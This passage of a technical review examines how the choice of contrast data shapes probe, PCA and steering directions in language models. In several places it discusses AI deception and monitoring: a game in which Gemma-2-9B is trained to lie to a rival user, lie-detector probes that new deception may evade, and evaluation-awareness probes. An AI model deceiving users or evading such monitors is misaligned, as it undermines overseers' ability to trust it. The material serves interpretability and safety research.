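The pattern matches the prediction. SorryBench's topics, especially unqualified professional advice, might be closer to the non-safety categories for other reasons. But its hate-speech and crime categories each average 0.47, and it is hard to see why a request for hate speech should resemble an incomplete question more than WildGuardMix's harmful requests do.

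Some of the similarity comes from content. CoCoNot's safety category has an average cosine of 0.85 with the SorryBench categories, compared with 0.48 for CoCoNot's non-safety categories. Both figures compare the same two datasets and use the same benign pool, so the extra similarity must come from the requests. The shared baseline supports Joad and colleagues' conclusion that safety refusals and other refusals have different directions, but it weakens the case for treating a cosine near 0.5 as evidence of a common component.

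Redrawing the prompts does not reveal the problem, because every sample has the same systematic difference between its two sides. Directions from repeated samples of the same category therefore had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with one another. For the same reason, giving each category its own random draw from the benign pool would change little. Each category needs benign prompts that match it in source, topic and format.

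When harmless prompts from one dataset are the contrast set, Olmo 3 7B's directions for harmful requests about drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence lie close together, and its direction for privacy violations lies further away. Part of this arrangement is already present in the randomly initialised network, before any training. The directions in that network also separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, probably because the two sets use different words.

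Comparing each category with a general direction for harm makes the baseline effect larger. If the general direction is the average of k category directions with pairwise cosines of 1/2, its expected cosine with each of them is √((k + 1)/(2k)). For seven categories this is 0.76, although the categories again share no concept.

### Reasoning against recall

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that distinguishes reasoning from recall. They took the mean activation at the last token of questions that mostly require reasoning, and subtracted the same mean for questions that mostly require memory.

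The reasoning side contained math word problems from GSM8K and a multilingual version of them. The memory side contained factual questions from PopQA and humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Hong and colleagues also split MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, between the two sides. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and questions above 0.5 went on the reasoning side.

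This contrast set is better than a comparison of two datasets because multiple-choice and non-English questions occur on both sides. PCA plots of four base models also show the same division in all six datasets. Hong and colleagues argue from this that the direction reflects reasoning rather than superficial features of the text.

But the design does not separate reasoning from calculation. The word problems consist of quantities and operations, and the MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o rated as reasoning probably include much of the mathematics and physics. A direction that tracks whether a question contains a calculation could produce the same plots. It could also explain why GPT-4o's scores correlate strongly with the position of MMLU-Pro questions along the direction (0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B). Researchers could test this by comparing number-free logic puzzles with factual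 questions about dates, populations and physical constants. If the direction tracks reasoning, the puzzles should score higher.

Two other observations are weaker evidence than they seem. Programming tasks fell near the boundary between the two groups, which Hong and colleagues say is because programming requires both reasoning and memory. But these tasks might also fall there because they have few of the features that distinguish either group. PC1 captured most of the difference between the two group means, but PCA tends to do this whenever a dataset contains two large, well-separated groups.

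The "single direction" in the title is a difference in means, which is always one vector, whatever the model does. Finding it therefore doesn't show that reasoning has only one direction. Similarly, fitting one truth direction to plain city statements doesn't show that truth has only one dimension.

### The list of roles is also a choice

A PCA of averages has no explicit contrast, but the choice of what to average similarly affects which directions it finds. *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, describes the main ways a model's activations vary as it plays different characters. The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to write a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses, then averaged the activations over the responses that fitted the role.

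They averaged full and partial role-playing separately, so some roles produced two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total. Explaining 70% of the variance among these vectors took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The same components explain only about a fifth to a third of the variance in ordinary chat replies.

In all three models, PC1 runs from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The researchers interpret PC1 as similarity to the default Assistant. The best evidence for this is that the model's average activation without a special role lies almost at one end of PC1, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. PCA doesn't guarantee this, and on the next nine components the same average lies much closer to the middle.

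However, the list of roles helps determine which component comes first. By the two-group formula, if 5% of the roles were fantastical instead of half, the gap between fantastical and professional roles would add about a fifth as much variance, so another distinction could become PC1. The correlation above 0.92 between the models' role positions on PC1 can't show whether the list matters, because all three models played the same 275 roles.

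The comparison with a base model has a similar limitation. The first three components in base Gemma had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in instruction-tuned Gemma, which the researchers take as a sign that the structure comes from pre-training. But the base model processed responses written by the instruction-tuned model, so both analyses used the same text and the same roles.

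The researchers also replaced the list of roles with a list of 240 character traits. PC1 then ran from traits such as calm and methodical to traits such as flippant and bitter. This also fits a contrast between the Assistant and other characters, and gives that interpretation useful support. However, the researchers developed both lists with the same AI model, and they say that the role list is probably incomplete.

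For most of their later experiments, the researchers replaced PC1 with a difference in means, which subtracts the mean of the vectors for full role-playing from the default Assistant's average activation. This direction does not depend on the order of the components, and its cosine with PC1 exceeded 0.71 at each model's middle layer. It still depends on which roles are on the list, because the mean of their vectors is the baseline. Adding many consultants and reviewers would move that baseline towards the Assistant and change the direction.

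Other studies use different lists of personas. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses personas that include refusal, frustration, Chinese and Indian culture, and writing with emoji. It interprets PC1 as the degree to which a persona constrains behaviour, with refusal at one end and frustration at the other. It also uses different models, so the list may not be the only reason its result differs. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applies the procedure from *The Assistant Axis* to lists chosen to contrast deceptive or sycophantic personas with honest ones. If deception dominates PC1 for such a list, that is partly because the researchers chose personas that differ in deception.

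*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures the effective number of dimensions in repeated random samples of 80% of its 1,000 personas. This tests whether the result depends on a few individual personas, but not whether it depends on the kinds of persona in the list, since every random sample has nearly the same mix. A more demanding test for the Assistant Axis would refit PCA after removing all the fantastical roles, and again after removing most of the professional ones. If the default Assistant still lay at the end of PC1 both times, the axis would be much less likely to be a product of the list.

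## Do directions from pooled data change the model's behaviour?

A better contrast set can isolate a concept more cleanly, but the model may still not use the resulting direction. That depends on what its later layers do with the activations.

### Features of the dataset and features of the model

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, t + n and n, where t is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is normally distributed noise with variance 4. A probe along (1, −1) cancels the noise and classifies every input correctly. The difference in means lies along (1, 0), where the two classes overlap and the AUROC is only 0.76.

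Let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activation, so that adding a small αv to the activation changes the output by about α(g · v). If the later layers add the two coordinates, g is (1, 1), and steering along the difference in means changes the output but steering along the perfect probe does not. If they subtract the second coordinate from the first, g is (1, −1), and the probe is the best steering vector of its length. The activations are identical in both cases, so no plot of them can show which is true.

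A property is a feature of the dataset if the inputs differ in it and the activations reflect the difference. It is a feature of the model only if the model learned to compute it or relies on it. The first condition is easy to meet because a model computes its activations from the text, so most visible properties of the text leave a trace in them. Even an untrained network's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts, as described earlier. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that a good measure should separate learned features from artefacts of the data or architecture, and reports that automated scores can fail to do so.

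*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two older checks on probes. The first, a control task, gives each word a random label. A probe that learns these labels easily may just be memorising words. The second check deletes the probe's direction and measures how much the model's performance changes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies an intervention of the second kind to a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks the probe into sparse-autoencoder features and ranks them twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlap by about 12%. Switching off features that rank high on both flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap between probe accuracy and causal effect also varies between models.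 In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models score fairly well on both, while Qwen3 14B often combines reasonable accuracy with a weak effect.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions can mislead too. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 or −1 depending on a concept, but later layers ignore it, while the second coordinate affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. Copying the component along (1, 1) from an input at (1, 0) to one at (−1, 0) produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, although the model never uses the (1, 1) direction to process the concept.

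### Predicting which instruction wins

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested both decoding and steering on conflicting instructions. For example, the system prompt might require JSON while the user's message requires plain English. The study has 41 such conflicts, each with an automatic check for which instruction the model followed. Every conflict is also tested with the two instructions swapped between the system prompt and the user's message, using 50 tasks and five styles of wording for each message.

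All eight models followed each instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B gave the system prompt less weight than a control with both instructions in the user's message would predict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore asked whether its activations still show which instruction it will follow.

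They recorded activations at the last token before the answer and balanced the two outcomes, so chance is 0.5. The best probe, the difference in means adjusted by the within-group covariance, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. But a classifier given only metadata (the conflict, the two wording styles and which instruction was in the system prompt) reached 0.80, because the model nearly always follows the user in some conflicts and not in others. The activations therefore add 17 percentage points over the metadata, although the probe beats chance by 47. The unadjusted difference in means reached 0.81, barely above the metadata classifier.

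Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 0.5. This is evidence against overfitting, but it can't rule out that the probe relies on the metadata, because shuffling also breaks the link between metadata and outcome.

Even the 17-point gap may overstate what the probe detects. The baseline has separate terms for the conflict and for which instruction is in the system prompt, but none for their combination. A model might always choose the first option in one conflict and the second option in another, whichever message asks for it. The combination would then completely determine which message wins, but the baseline would be at chance. A probe could pick up the combination from the activations without detecting any process that weighs the two messages. Adding a term for each combination would make the baseline fairer.

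Results from two other models also suggest that the pooled probe relies on differences between conflicts. The best pooled probes reached 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 in gpt-oss-20b, 20 and 16 points above their metadata baselines. Probes trained on one category of instruction averaged only 0.68 and 0.65 within that category and 0.50 and 0.56 on others. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop, but a general signal that the model will follow the system prompt should transfer better.

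### Steering towards the system prompt

The steering experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and four conflicts: JSON versus plain text, bulleted versus numbered lists, past versus present tense, and opening with "Hello" versus "Greetings". Each setting produced 768 answers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues excluded broken text from the compliance score because one setting seemed to raise compliance to 0.276 even though 98.3% of its answers were repetition loops.

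| Direction added | Strength | Genuine compliance with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| One conflict's probe | 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 0.530 |
| Best-separating pooled direction | Highest reported | 0.156 |

The pooled direction that best separated the outcomes hardly steered the model, while steering with the average of four probes quadrupled compliance. A pooled logistic regression probe also steered worse than the averaged probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say this is because the conflicts with the largest displacement between outcomes dominate a pooled direction.

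A two-conflict example shows how this could happen. Suppose the outcomes lie 10 apart along one axis in the first conflict and 1 apart along a perpendicular axis in the second. The pooled difference in means points along (10, 1), so steering at strength 7 moves activations by 7.0 along the first axis but only 0.7 along the second. Steering at the same strength along the average of one unit vector per conflict moves them by about 4.9 along each. This explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete, because the paper also describes the pooled probe as close in cosine similarity to the average, and two nearly parallel vectors should move activations by similar amounts in every conflict. It also concerns the logistic probe, not the covariance-adjusted direction that reached 0.156.

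The average could have worked by combining four separate signals, one for each conflict, without any shared signal for "follow the system prompt". If the four probes were perpendicular, their average at strength 7 would still move activations by 3.5 along each one. A single probe at strength 5 would move them by 5 along its own direction and not at all along the other three. Averaging the probes from three conflicts and using the result to steer the fourth would help distinguish the two explanations.

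At strength 7, six of the eight cases (four conflicts, each tested both ways round) exceeded 0.65, but two stayed near zero. The average direction worked when the system prompt asked for plain English and the user for JSON (0.85), but not when the requests were swapped. It also worked when the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user for the past (0.95), but again not when they were swapped. A vector that pushed the model towards ordinary present-tense prose would also produce these results. That can't explain the list and greeting conflicts, where the vector worked both ways round, so it may be only part of what the vector does.

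The 0.95 for tense should also be read with caution. The checker counted any answer without past-tense verbs as present tense, including some steered answers that had switched to the future. For example, one reply to a question about saving money told the user that they would not be able to find any practical ways to do so.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge that their causal evidence comes from one model and four conflicts, all about format, wording or style. It may not apply to conflicts about safety or meaning.

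### How general is the gap between probing and steering?

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. With Δμ for the difference in means and Σ_W for the within-group covariance, each direction is proportional to

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

A small λ gives a direction that avoids noisy dimensions, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. In the two-coordinate example above, the direction is proportional to (4 + λ, −4), so it matches the perfect probe (1, −1) at λ = 0 and approaches the difference in means (1, 0) as λ grows.

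Stronger steering can look more effective just because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the small-λ end than the best steering vector was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means.

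The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although a combination counted as a success if the best range for steering was "at or beyond" the best range for probing. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, but for sentiment it had 99–111%, so the choice between them made little difference there.

An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% better than the difference in means, but when the same texts were used for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. There is therefore good evidence that the best directions for probing and steering differ, but much weaker evidence that any particular compromise is best. This evidence comes from three models and mainly two concepts. For a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a question correctly, the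 probe steered almost as well as the difference in means in two of the three models.

These results help explain the 0.156 in the instruction study. The direction behind it uses the same formula with a tiny λ, which puts it at the probing end of the range. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not add the difference in means, the usual choice for steering, to the model.

### General and specific truth directions

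The Truthfulness Spectrum study found directions that separate true from false statements in every domain and others that do so in only one. Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

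The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so steering changed the model's confidence much more than its answers. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely rather than the correct one more likely.

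Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the test suits the specific directions, many of which come from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also includes sycophancy-related variation. In support of this, the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one. The other explanation is that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

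One problem with the second explanation is that the general direction can't be a sum of the specific directions in this experiment. Stratified INLP deletes the general directions before it looks for specific ones, so the specific directions are perpendicular to the general one. The general direction could be a sum of domain directions from the original activations, but Ying and colleagues didn't steer with those. The first explanation is easier to test. Researchers could fit the general direction without the sycophancy data and steer on the same questions, or keep the direction and steer on questions where the user pushes for a wrong answer. The result so far shows that this general direction is a poor way to steer factual answers, but a general truth direction could still affect other behaviour.

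### What an average steering effect can hide

A steering result is usually an average over test inputs, so it depends on their mix. If steering raises a score by 2 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1.1. If only a third of the inputs were of the first kind, the same model and vector would give an average effect of zero.

The post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In the first, researchers studied a sparse-autoencoder feature on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Removing the feature seemed to matter for the task as a whole, but the feature was active for only one of the two possible name orders. In the second, steering a model towards support for gun rights smoothly raised the average probability of the wanted answer, but lowered it on a significant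 fraction of individual questions.

In the second case, a larger study titled *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and measured the slope of each answer's score against steering strength. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. Some datasets had two clusters of inputs, one of which moved opposite to the intended direction.

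Part of the variation came from whether the wanted answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they computed the vectors. Balancing removes a label's direct contribution to the difference in means. This changes v in the formula α(g · v), but g still varies between inputs, so they can respond differently to the same vector. One dataset responded more when the wanted answer was B and another when it was A, so no single correction would work for both.

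More recent work gives similar figures. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven kinds of prompt for computing vectors on 36 of these datasets. The vectors from every kind had a positive average effect, but about a third of inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had similar average effects even when they pointed in very different directions (cosine similarity as low as 0.07). For some pairs of vectors, the effects on individual inputs were negatively correlated, so vectors with similar average effects can work on different inputs. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at normal strength failed on about a quarter of its prompts. Much stronger steering moved nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent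 or off-topic.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace the problem to a few directions along which small changes have large effects that vary from input to input. Removing these directions took away only 1–5% of a steering vector's squared length but improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than their headline result, that steering along these directions alone reverses the model's behaviour. They count an input as reversed if the steered model prefers the unwanted token, so the count could include inputs where the model already preferred that token and steering had no effect.

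The evidence is mixed on whether separation predicts which vectors will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that the size of the gap between the two sides explains 0.2% of the variance in steering quality across 50 behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, report a correlation of 0.76 between separation and steerability across 38 datasets and six models.

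The two studies measure different things. Bhattarai and Alhanai divide the squared gap by the variance within each side, and they measure changes in the scores of multiple-choice answers rather than the quality of generated text. Some of their correlation may also come from how they steer. They add multiples of the unnormalised difference in means, so a wider gap makes the added vector larger at every setting. This can't easily explain the whole correlation, because the average cosine between individual paired differences and the steering vector predicted steerability nearly as well.

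Braun likewise found that separation along the difference in means predicts steering success. Directions fitted by linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, completely separated the two groups of activations even in datasets where steering worked poorly. But Braun used the same 1,000 activations to fit these directions and to plot the separation, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

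## When should inputs be pooled, and when stratified?

The choice depends on the question. To find what varies most across the messages a chatbot receives, a researcher should pool the messages and weight each kind by its share of the traffic. The researcher has to state these shares, because changing them can change PC1. To find what distinguishes true statements from false ones regardless of topic, the researcher needs to keep topic from affecting the result, either by removing the differences between topics or by making each topic equally common among true and false statements.

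The choice is harder when the strata are related to the label, because it then depends on what causes what.

### Common causes, consequences and common effects

In Simpson's 1951 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, half of the patients given a medical treatment recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. But treated men recover more often than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women more often than untreated women (44% against 40%). The treatment looks useless overall because men recover more often but were less likely to receive it. Since sex affects both treatment and recovery, the solution is to compare patients within each sex and then average the results, weighting each sex by its share of all patients. This gives recovery rates of 51% with treatment and 47% without.

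For activations, the same adjustment replaces the pooled difference in means with

Σ p(z) (μ⁺_z − μ⁻_z), summed over the strata z,

where p(z) is the stratum's share of all inputs and the means come from inputs in that stratum. Topic often plays the role of sex. *CG-Probes* (2026) trains probes to predict a grade from embeddings of hospital patients' questions. Questions about liver metastases and questions about parking get different grades and also have different embeddings, so a probe could predict the grade by recognising the topic. To prevent this, the paper pairs each question with a higher-grade one on the same topic. It also keeps each cluster of topics entirely within the training, validation or test data.

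Splitting inputs by a consequence of the label can remove part of the label's effect. In the encyclopedia's example, birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Comparing only women with the same pregnancy status would hide this protective effect. Statistics alone can't identify such cases, because a common cause and an intermediate step can produce exactly the same data.

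Refusal is a similar intermediate step in language models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared harmful and harmless instructions that chat models had either refused or accepted. The activations clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction.

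Suppose that at this later position, a coordinate is 1 higher for harmful requests and another 3 higher when the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the coordinate averages 3.4 higher for harmful requests, which is the total effect of harmfulness. Among refused requests alone, or accepted ones alone, it averages only 1 higher for harmful requests. A researcher who split the data by refusal would therefore miss most of the total effect, but would correctly measure how much the activations reflect harmfulness apart from refusal.

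Zhao and colleagues were asking that second question. Their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to the clusters. A model may accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless, so the later activations could still reflect its judgement of harm. Their steering experiment, in which they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, is better evidence. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

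Refusal also depends on things other than harm, such as alarming words. Harmful requests that a model accepts probably have milder wording than those it refuses. Selecting on a common effect, here refusal, can therefore make harm and wording correlated within the accepted requests even if they are unrelated overall.

### Splitting by the model's own answer

Researchers sometimes keep only the questions that a model answers correctly, to make sure it knows the relevant facts. This filtering can create a principal component. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and, independently, half the answers are easy to guess. Each property has its own coordinate, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise, and the model answers correctly if at least one is present.

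Over all questions, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the variance is the same in every direction. Among the correct answers, only three combinations remain: known only, guessable only, or both. The correlation between the coordinates is now −0.5, and PC1 explains 75% of the variance. It runs from answers that are known but not guessable to answers that are guessable but not known. The filter alone produced this contrast, but a reader might conclude that the model represents recall and guessing as opposites.

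Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for how such a filter changes an average. If A is any quantity measured on every input and C is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, then

E[A | C = 1] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

They used it in a study of written reasoning, where they edited a step in a model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly. Over 1,000 arithmetic tasks, the score for GLM-5.3 was 7.4 percentage points higher when they counted only the tasks it had originally answered correctly. Differences between tasks with different numbers of operations accounted for 42.8% of this gap.

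A can also be an activation coordinate. If its correlation with correctness is 0.3, keeping only correct answers shifts the coordinate's mean by 0.3 standard deviations for a model that is right half the time, but only 0.1 for a model that is right 90% of the time. Filtering each model by its own answers can therefore make two models look different even if their activations have the same relationship to correctness. Comparing correct with incorrect answers avoids this problem if correctness is the label of interest.

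### The case for pooling

Pooling can cancel a feature whose sign differs between strata, as happens to f⁻ in a balanced mix of plain and negated statements. It can also separate labels that are identical within one stratum. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. When the user is an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so ally data alone cannot show which of them a probe has learned.

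Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone with only the ally probe might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth. The mixed probe had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The result does show that the information was still in the activations, although the probe may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt.

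Pooling also lets a monitor's training data match the mix of inputs it will receive in use, though that match may not last, since users can change what they ask. Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on data as varied as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still evade them.

### The costs of splitting

Small strata give noisy components. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 activations with 1,000 dimensions. The variance is 3 along one direction and 1 along every other, and this is true in every stratum. A standard result from random matrix theory gives the typical angle between the estimated PC1 and the real one:

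| Number of strata | Inputs in each | Error in PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16° |
| 10 | 1,000 | 45° |
| 100 | 100 | Close to 90° |

Below about 250 inputs, the estimated PC1 has almost no relation to the real one. With ten strata, the errors point in unrelated directions, so the PC1s of any two strata are about 60° apart. A reader could easily conclude from this that each stratum has its own main direction, although they all share the same one.

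Fitting a separate probe to each stratum can also create differences between strata. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the system prompt for the secret-bit game. When each version had its own ally-trained probe, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a 15th version scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. On one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the version's own probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986.

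Splitting also gives researchers more plots to choose from. With five yes/no properties, a researcher can leave each one unrestricted or fix it at either value, which allows 3⁵ = 243 pools. Some will probably show the expected pattern by chance.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts matters when probing for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 contrasts with identical task text. For each contrast, Noël computed a difference in means in four sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured how well it separated a fixed set of 400 test and deployment prompts. The correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and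 both results fall within this range.

With only four models, a correlation beyond ±0.8 would appear by chance about 20% of the time if score and size were unrelated and roughly normally distributed. Noël found that each contrast gave a similar slope on separate halves of the 400 prompts. This rules out noise from the choice of prompts but doesn't show that the slope would hold for other models. Still, both signs also appeared across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

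Noël also estimated how reliably the score ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one contrast, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, but unlimited contrasts would raise it to 0.541. Averaging over many wordings therefore improves reliability much more than collecting more data with one.

### Designs between pooling and splitting

A researcher can replace the shares p_g in the pooled mean and covariance with weights that don't depend on how many inputs each stratum has. Equal weights stop a large stratum from dominating, but they amplify the noise in small ones. If one stratum has 2,000 inputs and another has 20, equal weights make each input in the small stratum count 100 times as much as one in the large stratum. By a common measure, this reduces the effective sample size from 2,020 to about 79.

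Weights can also correct for some kinds of selection. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) steered models on a social bias test that includes the option "unknown". Steering changed which questions the models answered, and in one case the bias score among answered questions rose from 0.029 to 0.115. Li and colleagues also computed the score separately for each question template and weighted the templates by their shares before steering. The weighted score rose only to 0.068, so the change in the mix of templates explains about 55% of the apparent increase. The weights can't correct for changes in which questions the model answered within a template.

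Subtracting each stratum's mean removes the covariance between strata, but it can also shrink the label's effect. In the earlier reversal, where 90% of the plain statements but only 10% of the negated ones were true, it restores the correct sign but shrinks the difference between true and false from −1 to −0.36. Averaging the differences within strata keeps it at −1.

A crossed design includes every combination of the label and another property, as in the evaluation-awareness study that varied context and format separately. It balances only the properties the researcher crosses with the label, and crossing six yes/no properties requires 64 combinations.

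*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari et al., 2026) added "True" or "False" to both correct and wrong answers from a model, and trained probes to predict whether the added word was right. Properties of the answer alone, such as its length, can't predict this label. The probes transferred to new datasets better than ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b on one dataset, their AUROC was 0.745, compared with 0.654 for the ordinary probes.

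However, this design doesn't vary length independently of correctness. If correct answers tend to be shorter, a short answer followed by "True" is still more likely to have the right label than a long one. The probes were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations. Bhandari and colleagues also acknowledge that the two kinds of probe used different token positions, which could explain some of the improvement.

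**Regression.** Some confounders are continuous, such as the area of a place when the label is its population. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, report a rank correlation of 0.574 between area and population across 9,722 places. A probe that detected only population, and had a correlation of 0.8 with it, would therefore have a correlation of about 0.46 with area. Partial correlation removes this indirect link. For a probe's prediction a, a target b and a confounder z, it is

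r(a, b | z) = (r(a, b) − r(a, z) r(b, z)) / √((1 − r(a, z)²)(1 − r(b, z)²)).

In the example, r(a, b) is 0.46 and r(a, z) r(b, z) is 0.8 × 0.574, so the result is zero.

Takagi and colleagues found that area and population overlap unevenly in Llama 3.1 8B. The population probe's correlation with population was above 0.7 with area held fixed, while the area probe's correlation with area was below 0.6 with population held fixed. When they applied the area probe to questions about population, its predictions correlated with population at above 0.4, even after adjusting for area. When they applied the population probe to questions about area, its correlation with area was below 0.3 after adjusting for population. A direction labelled "area" may therefore partly reflect population.

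A researcher can make the same adjustment by regressing each activation coordinate on area and running PCA on the residuals. This also removes some of the variation in population, about a third of it if both are measured as ranks (0.574² ≈ 0.33). Whether to adjust depends on the causal question. Larger places tend to have more people, so area is partly a cause of population. It makes sense to adjust for area when looking for a population direction, but adjusting for population when looking for an area direction would remove part of area's total effect.

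Regression removes only the kind of relationship it models, usually a linear one, and only for the confounders included in it. Takagi and colleagues adjusted for one confounder at a time. Latitude has a correlation of −0.26 with area and −0.29 with population, so adjusting for area alone would leave some of latitude's influence in a population direction.

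## What should be checked and reported before reading structure from a plot?

A direction in a language model's activations can seem to mean one thing on one dataset and something else on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, an early language model. They took neurons from its last layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

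Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron differs from a random direction. A linear classifier could tell the datasets apart from their activations, so each dataset covers its own region of activation space, and the sentences furthest along any direction lie in a different place for each dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test interpretations on several datasets.

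Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that the problem extends to dimensionality reduction. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then took the 32-dimensional vectors that one attention layer compares and projected them onto a few components fitted to 1,000 training sequences. Four components were enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original model on bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often disagreed with it.

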